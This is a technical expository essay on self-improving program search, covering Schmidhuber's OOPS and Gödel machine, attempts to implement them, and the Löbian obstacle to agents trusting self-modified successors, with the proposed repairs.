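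A more practical approach is to give the search some prior knowledge. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a program for a new problem should be able to refer to solutions of earlier ones. If a 15-bit reference replaces a 100-bit routine, the program is 85 bits shorter and the search is 2^85 times faster. Achille and Soatto (2025) generalize this relation in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up from past data equals the amount of algorithmic information the data share with the solution, so 20 shared bits can make the search at most about a million times faster. They also show that if a simple process generates the tasks, past data contain little to learn, so the possible speed-up is small. *The program is still there* (2026) reaches a similar limit for searches guided by candidates' scores, in which each bit of structure that a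 designer builds in replaces at most one bit of the remaining search.

A search can also allot time to programs by learned probability instead of length. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) obtains candidate programs by giving a language model examples of inputs and outputs and asking for code that fits them. If Levin's search used such probabilities, finding a program with a probability of one in a million would take a million times the program's running time, even if the program were thousands of bits long. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless for a program to which the model assigned a probability near zero.

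### A searcher that reuses its solutions

Neither Levin's search nor Hutter's changes as it works. Even after a thousand problems, either one would start the next with the same order of candidates and the same shares of time. The programs that a universal search runs include better searchers, and Hutter uses this to compare two versions of Levin's method. The cruder version runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on. Since the more refined version is itself one of these programs, the cruder version is slower by at most a constant factor. But the cruder version never replaces itself with the refined one. Candidates always come from the same generator, so the process is not recursive in Wang's sense.

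Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) allows part of the search to change. It receives a series of tasks and stores each successful program in memory that no later program can overwrite. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one, and it needs to test these programs only on the new task. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which it tests on all the tasks so far. If neither half succeeds within the time limit, OOPS doubles the limit and tries again.

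A new program can call the stored ones or edit copies of them. It can also change the order of the search. OOPS builds a program one instruction at a time and runs the beginning before it has chosen the rest. The beginning can raise the probability of certain instructions, so OOPS tries continuations that contain them sooner. Schmidhuber shows that if a program p has probability P(p) and solves the task in k steps, OOPS needs at most about 8k/P(p) steps, apart from hardware overheads. The 8 is the product of three factors of up to two, which come from splitting the time in half, doubling the limit, and resetting the memory after failed attempts.

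Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short program can produce all the moves by calling itself to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, then calling itself again to put the others on top.

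With no earlier tasks to learn from, OOPS failed to get beyond three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier series of tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for each n up to 30. OOPS solved the first five cases with clumsy code that grew longer each time. On the sixth, it found a short program that writes a one, calls itself for n − 1, and writes a two. This program solved all the remaining cases, and the whole series took about 0.3 days.

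OOPS then solved the puzzle for one disk in under a millisecond, but two disks took more than a day. After about three days, while working on three disks, it found a general program of ten instructions, which it then used for every stack of up to 30 disks. The experiment took about four days, during which OOPS tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

The first three of those ten instructions raise the probability of the instructions in the stored program for ones and twos, including those that define a procedure and make it call itself. The other seven build the solution. Schmidhuber calculated that those seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14 without the first three, whereas the full program of ten had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, about 2,000 times higher. He puts the gain at roughly a thousandfold and estimates that the search would otherwise have taken several years.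 Both figures come from the probabilities, and the only direct comparison is the week-long run that failed.

Schmidhuber supplied much of the knowledge that made the experiment work. He included instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs, raised the initial probabilities of some instructions, and chose a training series whose solution also calls itself. He notes that if OOPS had started with only the seven instructions in the solution, all equally likely, the solution would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^−6. That is about 13,000 times the probability that OOPS achieved by learning, so a person's good choice of instructions would have helped more than the change OOPS made to its own search.

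OOPS can't choose its own training tasks. Given only a hard problem, it doesn't store solutions to easier ones along the way, and solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the hard problem alone. Stored programs also become harder to find and reuse as the store grows. Search time still grows exponentially with the length of any code a new task requires that isn't in the store. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit of speed, might find an extra 200 bits of program in a minute if the program ran for 10^20 steps. He expects that 300 bits would stay out of reach for centuries.

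A program's changes to the search order last only while OOPS is extending that program. The equal division of time, the doubling of the limit and the rule for storing solutions never change, even if a better arrangement exists. Schmidhuber's next proposal, the Gödel machine, searches for proofs about its own code, including parts like these.

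## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

The rules that govern OOPS's search never change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program without such fixed rules. It can replace any part of its software, including the part that looks for replacements, but only after proving that the replacement is worthwhile. The name refers to Kurt Gödel's self-referential sentences, since the program proves theorems about its own code. Schmidhuber points out that any ordinary computer running the right software is a Gödel machine, so a Gödel machine can't compute anything that other computers can't.

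### A solver and a searcher

The first version of the software has two main parts that share the computer's time. The solver does the machine's job and can be any existing program, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot. It doesn't have to do the job well. The searcher looks for proofs that some change to the software would improve it.

The machine has a single life of T steps, during which it receives inputs, produces outputs and collects rewards. Its objective is the total reward it can expect from the present step t until the end:

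u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where r is the reward at each step and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Time spent searching for proofs is time in which the solver could have earned something, so u includes the cost of the search. Schmidhuber allows any objective that a formal system can express. For example, a machine whose task is to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could receive a reward of 1/t for a result at step t.

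The Gödel machine uses proofs because it has only one life, and a proof can predict how a program will do without running it. Levin's search can try millions of programs because it can check each answer quickly. But if the task is to control a robot for life, fully testing one control program takes the whole life and leaves no time to use the result.

### What the searcher reasons from

The searcher starts with a list of axioms, which its programmers write.

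| Subject of the axioms | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware | Unless the program jumps elsewhere, the number of the next instruction rises by one |
| Rewards and costs | A certain input signal adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Inputs follow one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Mathematics | The usual rules for numbers, strings of symbols and probabilities |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the machine's own program |
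| Objective | The formula for u |

The initial-state axioms require the program to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and Schmidhuber notes that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

Hutter's method goes through proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs proof techniques, which are small programs that write proofs. A loop of a few instructions might write a proof with a million similar lines, which a search by length would never reach. As in Levin's search, each technique gets a share of the running time in proportion to its initial probability, which is higher for shorter techniques.

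A technique can change the current proof only through a few special instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Since no instruction can add an unjustified line, all proofs are valid and the machine doesn't need a separate program to check them.

One instruction reads part of the memory and records what it finds as a theorem, such as "at step 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". The machine can then use its inputs and the results of programs it has already run as premises. Some of the memory changes while it is being read, so the instruction first checks whether the relevant part will stay the same until the reading is finished, and does nothing if it won't.

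### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. A single bit in memory, the switchbit, controls whether switchprog runs. The proof must end with the target theorem, which compares two futures that begin in the same state at some time t1 and differ only in this bit:

u(state at t1, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t1, with switchbit = 0).

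On the left, switchprog takes control. On the right, the current software p keeps running, including its searcher, which may find a different rewrite later.

The theorem has to name a future time, t1, because the machine's state keeps changing while the searcher works. When a proof technique proves a target theorem, the machine checks that it still has time to set the switchbit before t1. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t1 has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. Otherwise, the search continues. Switchprog can then overwrite everything except the few parts of memory that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

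Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns half a unit of reward per step. The searcher has found a rewrite that takes 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and then doubles the rate to one unit per step.

| Choice | Reward before the rewrite | Reward after the rewrite | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never rewrite | 500 | none | 500 |
| Rewrite now | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Rewrite after 200 steps | 100 | 700 | 800 |

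The searcher has to prove more than that 900 exceeds 500, because the right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of whatever the current software would go on to do. That value is 800 if the software would make the same rewrite 200 steps later, and it could be much higher if the software would find a better one. The searcher therefore needs an upper limit on the value of continuing with the current software.

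The axioms might supply one. Suppose they imply that no program can earn more than one unit per step, and that every rewrite takes at least 100 steps without reward. If the machine continues for k steps before its next rewrite, it can earn at most

0.5k + (900 − k) = 900 − 0.5k,

which is less than 900 whenever k is at least 1. This proof is only a few lines long, yet it covers every rewrite the searcher might ever find, without listing any of them.

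If rewards have no such limit, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose the searcher needs another 200 steps to find a second rewrite, which also takes 100 steps but raises the rate to two units per step. Waiting for it yields 100 units before the rewrite and 1,400 after it, a total of 1,500. If the machine makes the first rewrite now and keeps searching, it earns nothing for 100 steps, 200 units during the search, nothing for another 100 steps, and finally 1,200 units, a total of 1,400. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms won't make that rewrite, even though it would double the rate of reward. A rule that compared only the present rates would wrongly accept it. The target theorem works more like Wang's consistent score, which rates a program by what it leads to.

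### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the formal system can express the objective u and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under these conditions, if the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, then starting that switchprog has a higher expected utility than leaving p in place until the searcher produces another switchprog.

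In the proof, the machine can either run the present switchprog at t1 or keep searching, and the second option includes every switchprog the searcher might produce later. If one of them made it better to wait, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse but a large one would help.

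This argument requires more than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, an axiom might say that multiplication takes one step on a computer where it takes three. Nothing in the system contradicts the axiom, but a proof that relies on it could lead the machine to adopt slower code. At least the axioms used in the proof must be true of the actual computer and its environment.

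The theorem applies only once the machine has proved a target theorem, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever do so. The machine could search for as long as it runs without finding a proof, or find its first only after a billion years.

What counts as "globally optimal" also depends on the searcher. In the example with 1,000 steps left, some rewrite might raise the rate to 100 units per step. If the searcher would need 5,000 steps to find it, that rewrite adds nothing to the value of waiting, so the machine can correctly settle for 900 units. The optimum also depends on the axioms, because they determine which rewrites a proof could justify.

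Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, in which the left-hand side only has to be at least as large as the right. The machine then changes itself whenever it can prove that doing so will not make things worse.

### Why one level is enough

The sorting tuner needed a separate meta-objective to improve its own code, and a program that improved tuners would need another. The Gödel machine uses the same utility function u for every rewrite, including rewrites of its own searcher. The searcher is part of the software p, so the axioms describe it too, and a faster searcher raises the expected reward by finding other improvements sooner.

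Suppose a machine has 10,000 steps left and earns half a unit per step. Its searcher needs 4,000 steps to find a rewrite that doubles this rate, and each rewrite takes 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. The machine would earn 2,000 units before the rewrite and 5,900 after it, or 7,900 in total. If it first spends 100 steps on making the searcher twice as fast, it finds the same rewrite after another 2,000 steps. It then earns 1,000 units before the second rewrite and 7,800 after it, or 8,800 in total. The faster searcher adds 900 units, although the searcher earns no reward directly.

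A change that helped the machine find better searchers would also get its value from the rewards at the end of the chain. Schmidhuber therefore says that the levels of improvement collapse into one. He uses the same reasoning to answer the worry that a good first rewrite could lead to a destructive second one. The proof for the first rewrite must account for everything that follows from it, including later rewrites.

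Such proofs can be difficult if the successor will also act on proofs. The searcher then has to prove that the successor's proofs will lead to good actions, but Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the truth of its own theorems.

The proof need not calculate either side of the comparison. For example, if a subroutine of the searcher can run twice as fast with exactly the same results, and the edit takes a negligible part of the machine's life, the change is worthwhile whatever the value of u. Schmidhuber expects that limited rewrites like this one will often be easier to justify than complete ones. He also gives the example of a machine that needs food at 8 p.m., when the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave now and work out the best route later.

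Schmidhuber also considers more drastic rewrites. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it received no reward in that time, it would need at least 11% more reward per year afterwards to make up the loss. In an environment where the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. It can even change its objective, but only if it proves that the change is useful according to the present one. This stops it from adopting a new objective merely because it would be easy to satisfy.

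### What incompleteness rules out

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the machine's formal system, if consistent, cannot prove some true statements. One of these can be that a particular rewrite would be an improvement, in which case the machine would not make that rewrite even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose a Gödel machine runs indefinitely and spends a tenth of its time searching all the proofs in its own formal system for a contradiction. If a contradiction existed and the machine missed it, the loss would outweigh anything the machine could gain by skipping the search. Deleting the search is therefore an improvement if and only if the system is consistent. If the system could prove that the deletion is worthwhile, it could also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot do that, so the machine keeps a useless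 search forever.

Its programmers could add an axiom stating that the original system is consistent. The machine could then prove that it should delete the routine, but the enlarged system could not prove its own consistency either, and the machine would fail on a similar example. The machine can't easily add such axioms itself. Schmidhuber's example of a change to the axioms is adding theorems that already follow from them, which may save time but does not let the machine prove any new theorem.

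A fixed lifetime makes this obstacle less serious. The routine could then check only a finite number of proofs, and a true claim about finitely many cases always has a proof in principle, even if the machine doesn't have time to find it. Schmidhuber makes a similar reply to an objection based on Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns what programs do on infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

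Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a program that simulates its own code before changing it. They argue that its rewrites are equivalent to a Gödel machine's, so the optimality theorem applies to it too. They also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. A Gödel machine does not need such a procedure, because it can skip a change when it finds no proof either way, though it may end up skipping nearly all of them.

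### Useful changes without proofs

Programmers constantly adopt changes that have worked in tests without proving anything about them, and many of these changes turn out to be useful. Schmidhuber's general answer to incompleteness, that people can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, is therefore too hasty.

A better answer is that the objective is an expected value, so the machine has to prove only that a change raises the expected reward. Test results can be premises in such a proof, because the machine can read them from its memory. If the axioms include a statistical model that links tests to later performance, the searcher may be able to construct the proof from a hundred successful tests. The machine can justify running experiments in the same way, if it can prove that the information is worth more than the time it takes to collect.

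Much therefore depends on the model in the axioms. Schmidhuber answers doubts about using proofs in an uncertain world by noting that mathematicians already prove theorems about learning from random data, so the machine can use the ordinary axioms of probability. He also extends the design to unreliable hardware, where the machine could at best prove that a statement holds with a certain probability. These replies show that a formal system can express uncertainty, but not that anyone can write axioms about a real environment that are both true and informative. If the set of possible environments is narrow, the real one may be missing from it. If the set is very wide, it may contain environments where almost any given rewrite does harm, which makes it hard to prove that a rewrite helps on average.

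### The cost of the first proof

Schmidhuber claims that the main advantage of his design over Levin's and Hutter's is that it can reduce the enormous constants in their running times. Unlike their designs, a Gödel machine can replace its search procedure with a faster one if it finds a proof that the switch is worthwhile.

But the original searcher has to find the first proof at its original speed. If a suitable proof technique has probability P, the search takes on the order of 1/P times as long as running the technique. Suppose the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions and the shortest suitable technique uses 20 of them, twice as many as the program that OOPS found for the Towers of Hanoi. Then 1/P is 64^20, or about 1.3 × 10^36. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 42 billion years, even if the technique ran for only one step.

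Schmidhuber replies that the difficulty depends on the task and the axioms, and that some first proofs are trivial. Suppose the solver is a time-limited version of Hutter's AIXI. This program prepares for a very long time before it acts. Suppose also that the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever, and that the axioms describe this. A short proof then shows that the machine should interrupt its preparations and start pressing. The example shows that target theorems can be easy to prove, but here the programmers have practically written the answer into the axioms.

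Later proofs might come faster. If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can store the successful proof technique and reuse it, as OOPS does with its solutions. Programmers can also give the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems these should be, which he treats as the remaining practical question.

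Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects in his notes on the paper that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating". He argues that the searcher is the hard part, so if a Gödel machine would amount to general AI, building one must be as hard as building general AI. The charge of cheating is unfair if taken literally, since Schmidhuber specifies a searcher that would work with enough time. But Zhang's point about difficulty is fair for any machine that has to produce results within a human lifetime. The optimality theorem holds whichever searcher the machine starts with, but it does not help build a fast one.

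### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on an implementation. Their short paper *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), restates the target theorem in a form closer to working code. The original theorem adds up the rewards of all remaining time steps, each the execution of one elementary instruction. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber therefore represent the future by a continuation, a record of what the program will execute next. The record goes only as far as necessary. For example, if the next command is "if B, then do C, otherwise do D", the record need not spell out C or D until the result of B is available.

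The new target theorem compares two continuations from the same state. In one, the machine waits until a given time and runs switchprog. In the other, it keeps dividing its time between the solver and the searcher. The machine evaluates both with the utility function in its present software. If it used the rewritten software's function instead, it could justify any rewrite by including a more generous function.

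Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to find a proof. The machine can start with a promising change, such as an optimization that compilers already use, and choose a switching time far enough ahead to allow for the proof. It then works on a copy of its own state and tries to prove or refute the target theorem before that time. Or it can generate theorems from the axioms and check whether any has the right form. The two methods can also be combined, which is why the paper's title refers to a family of machines.

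They call it harmless to add a searcher to an existing program because, until the first rewrite, the searcher only uses a fixed share of the computing time, say half, and a computer that is twice as fast makes up for the loss. This holds if a faster computer is available. Without one, in the example with 1,000 steps left, a machine that gave half its time to a fruitless search would earn 250 units instead of 500. They also warn programmers that a machine with a badly chosen objective will tend towards a poor program.

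*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview about the state of the project. By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in which a running program could read and alter its own source code, its variables and the list of procedures it was in the middle of executing. Sleight divided its work into very small blocks, and a program could start inspecting itself between any two of them, which gave it about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

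Older systems of this kind used a "reflective tower", in which one interpreter (a program that runs other programs) ran inside another, in theory without end. A program could change how it ran by altering the interpreter running it. Sleight gets the same effect with one interpreter and a stack of saved states, a design Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow".

Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but not that of the searcher. He was still working on a description of Sleight's operations that programs inside Sleight could reason about, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that what they reason about doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine reasons about running code that includes the prover. Steunebrink was not optimistic that anyone could simply start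 such a program and wait for results, and he was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small seed program.

No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine yet. In their review of systems built on language models, Zhang and colleagues conclude that practical designs have replaced proofs with statistical estimates or test results. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires a statistical certificate for each change.

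### Language models as proof searchers

Language models can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose built-in checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. An unreliable model can therefore waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) uses synthetic training data and self-correction to scale up theorem proving. Goedel-Code-Prover (2026) applies proof search to code verification, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) addresses the same task for real-world software. Despite their names, the two Goedel provers are not Gödel machines. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) comes closer by combining Lean proofs with agents that modify themselves.

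Schmidhuber's theorem allows any initial searcher, so a language model could replace his search through all proof techniques. It might take minutes to find a first proof that his searcher would not reach in billions of years, but the machine would still need true axioms about its environment.

The target theorem also differs from those usually proved in code verification. A prover can verify a sorting routine by showing that it puts every list in order, but to justify a rewrite it must show that the whole system will receive more reward over the rest of its lifetime than it would by continuing to search. An agent's proof of a benchmark theorem does not establish whether the last change to the agent was a good one. If the software includes a large neural network, a proof about its future rewards may also have to account for billions of learned parameters that nobody can summarize in a few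 axioms.

The easiest rewrites to justify by proof are probably those that save time without changing any output. A prover could show that a new version of a routine gives the same results in fewer steps, then use a general argument to show that the time saved outweighs the time spent switching. The sorting tuner began with edits of this kind, and their benefits soon ran out.

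## Whether a system can trust a successor that reasons as it does

A proof that a faster sorting routine gives the same outputs as the old one covers everything the routine will ever do. A successor that looks for proofs and acts on them is harder to approve, because the current program can't compute what the successor will prove without doing the successor's work itself.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It changes their setting only after proving in a formal system T that the new setting won't flood the town downstream. A candidate successor follows the same rule but finds proofs ten times as fast, so it can react sooner to heavy rain. Under its rule, the program can hand over the gates only after proving that the candidate won't flood the town.

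An engineer would argue that the candidate will use only safe settings, because it uses a setting only if T proves it safe, and whatever T proves is true. This argument doesn't mention any particular setting, so the engineer doesn't need to predict what the candidate will do. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess master can predict who will win without being able to predict the master's moves.

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) names this kind of reasoning after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a much more intelligent being will do. Fallenstein and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied the problem in a 2013 draft. Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which describes "tiling" agents. These agents approve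 the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

The weak point in the engineer's argument is the claim that whatever T proves is true. People may have good reasons to believe this, but the dam program needs a proof of it in T, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that such a proof is almost never possible.

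Let T be a formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. By Löb's theorem, for any sentence φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ looks harmless, since it claims only that T isn't wrong about φ. But T can prove even this much only if it can prove φ itself. The derivation relies on three facts about T:

- If T proves a statement A, it also proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce.
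- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which means that proofs can be combined.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside T.

The derivation also needs a self-referential sentence ψ, "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's method for building such sentences, which resembles Kleene's recursion theorem for programs, guarantees that T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

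| Step | T proves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), and the first two facts carry this over to proofs |
| 2 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Second fact, applied to step 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □φ | The third fact supplies □□ψ |
| 4 | □ψ → φ | Step 3 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 5 | ψ | Step 4 is equivalent to ψ |
| 6 | □ψ | First fact, applied to step 5 |
| 7 | φ | Steps 4 and 6 |

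Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) interprets the general result to mean that a proof system can't trust itself about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

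The problem also arises outside formal mathematics, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

### The Löbian obstacle

The dam program can read the candidate's code and prove in T that the candidate uses a setting s only if T proves that s is safe. The program still needs a proof in T, for every setting s, that if T proves s is safe, then s is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for settings that T can already prove safe.

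Suppose one of the ten possible settings opens every gate and floods the town. If all of T's theorems are true, T can't prove this setting safe. By Löb's theorem, T also can't prove that if it proves the setting safe, then the setting is safe. The program therefore can't use the engineer's argument to rule out the possibility that the candidate will prove this setting safe and open every gate. It keeps the old software, although the old software follows the same rule and is no safer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

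A limit on the length of the candidate's proofs, like a Gödel machine's fixed lifetime, would make the missing claim provable in principle, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. Löb's theorem still rules out a single proof that works for every limit.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the obstacle in a simple agent. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted. The suggester proposes an action and a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the fallback. It treats a change to its own code like any other action.

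If T's theorems are true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. But it can't repeat that argument in T to approve a successor of the same design, even when the successor has an equally good fallback. Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback policy is to keep choosing actions by proof, and that it would then be very difficult for the suggester to prove that anything else is better.

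### The button that nobody presses

If the programmers added the missing axiom, that whatever T proves is true (where T includes the new axiom), then by Löb's theorem T would prove every statement. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback policy, so every action would pass the check.

An informal example shows what can go wrong when an agent trusts a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits now, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later version reasons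 in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Each version has a reason to wait only because it trusts the next version's reasoning. An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the extra axiom can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents useful rewrites, but here it also prevents a disastrous delay. Any repair to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

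### Passing control to a different theory

The simplest repair is to let each program trust only theories weaker than its own. T0 is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 adds to ZFC the axioms that whatever ZFC proves is true, T2 adds the same claim about T1, and so on. A program that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7's axioms include the claim that T6's theorems are true. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T0, and a program that uses T0 can't approve another successor in this way.

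The programmers could start at a much higher level. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove it exists. A program that rewrote itself every second would run out of levels in less than twelve days if it started at level one million, but it could continue for more than 31,000 years from level one trillion. The number of rewrites is therefore not much of a practical limit. Oddly, though, every improvement in the program must come with a weaker theory, even when the old theory was fine. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

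Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, which replaces the level number with a symbol, κ, whose value the theory leaves open. Roughly, a program may accept what its successor proves about κ after replacing κ with κ − 1, so every program in the chain can use the same theory. The LessWrong discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that no program in the chain ever discovers anything about κ, so each can always approve the next. This answers the objection that the chain must end because some program would eventually discover that κ is too small. The guarantees, however, depend on a number that nobody has fixed.

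Fallenstein and Soares consider another construction more promising. It is an infinite sequence of theories whose theorems are all true, in which each theory proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements. The chain of rewrites can then continue forever. The class contains statements that something holds at every time t, where a computer can check the claim for any particular t. "The town stays dry every day" is an example, provided a computer can calculate what happens on each day.

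A single flood would refute that statement, but no amount of waiting would refute "somebody will press the button eventually". The second statement therefore falls outside the class, and the theories need not trust one another about it. The restriction excludes the kind of claim the procrastination paradox depends on.

Comparisons of long-run reward can also take this form if later rewards count for less and less. If one plan's total reward were lower than another's, the rewards over a long enough finite period would be sufficient to show it, because later rewards could change the totals only slightly. Fallenstein and Soares use this to outline how an agent could justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The construction requires exact, computable utilities, which few real environments have.

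### Reflection in a proof assistant

HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. It uses higher-order logic (HOL). In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4 to implement a limited form of trust. Their implementation contains two copies of the logic. HOL4 runs the outer copy, and the inner copy is a description of the logic written within the outer one.

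Earlier work had proved in the outer logic that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model. A model is a universe of objects in which the inner statements have a meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a particular model in which the inner symbols mean the same as their outer counterparts. For example, given an expression for the number after x, the program proves that the inner expression refers to the model's copy of that number. If the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true in this model and, because the meanings match, also holds in the outer logic.

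By Gödel's theorem, a system needs an extra assumption to justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a universe large enough to contain a model of the inner logic, which is equivalent to assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The outer logic uses this assumption to justify trusting the inner logic, but the inner logic can't use it again to trust a third copy. To allow repeated rewrites, they added a version of parametric polymorphism that assumes an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

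MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition serve many types of object. One reason for the project was to find such engineering problems, which the mathematical theory alone might not reveal. Fallenstein and Kumar had implemented the reasoning that a self-replacing program would need, but not yet such a program. They planned to build toy models of agents in HOL next.

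### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so it might not apply to a system that works with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

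Such a system can't know its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "the probability that the system gives to G is below 1/2". If the system knew that this probability was below 1/2, it would be certain of G, and the probability would be 1. If it knew that the probability was 1/2 or more, it would be certain that G is false, and the probability would be 0. Christiano and his co-authors therefore required only approximate self-knowledge. Whenever a probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. G then has a probability of exactly 1/2, and the system remains unsure whether it is slightly less.

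Fallenstein and Soares report that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems that use proofs. Demski and colleagues point out that the system is also impossible to compute in practice.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a computable alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it computes longer. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

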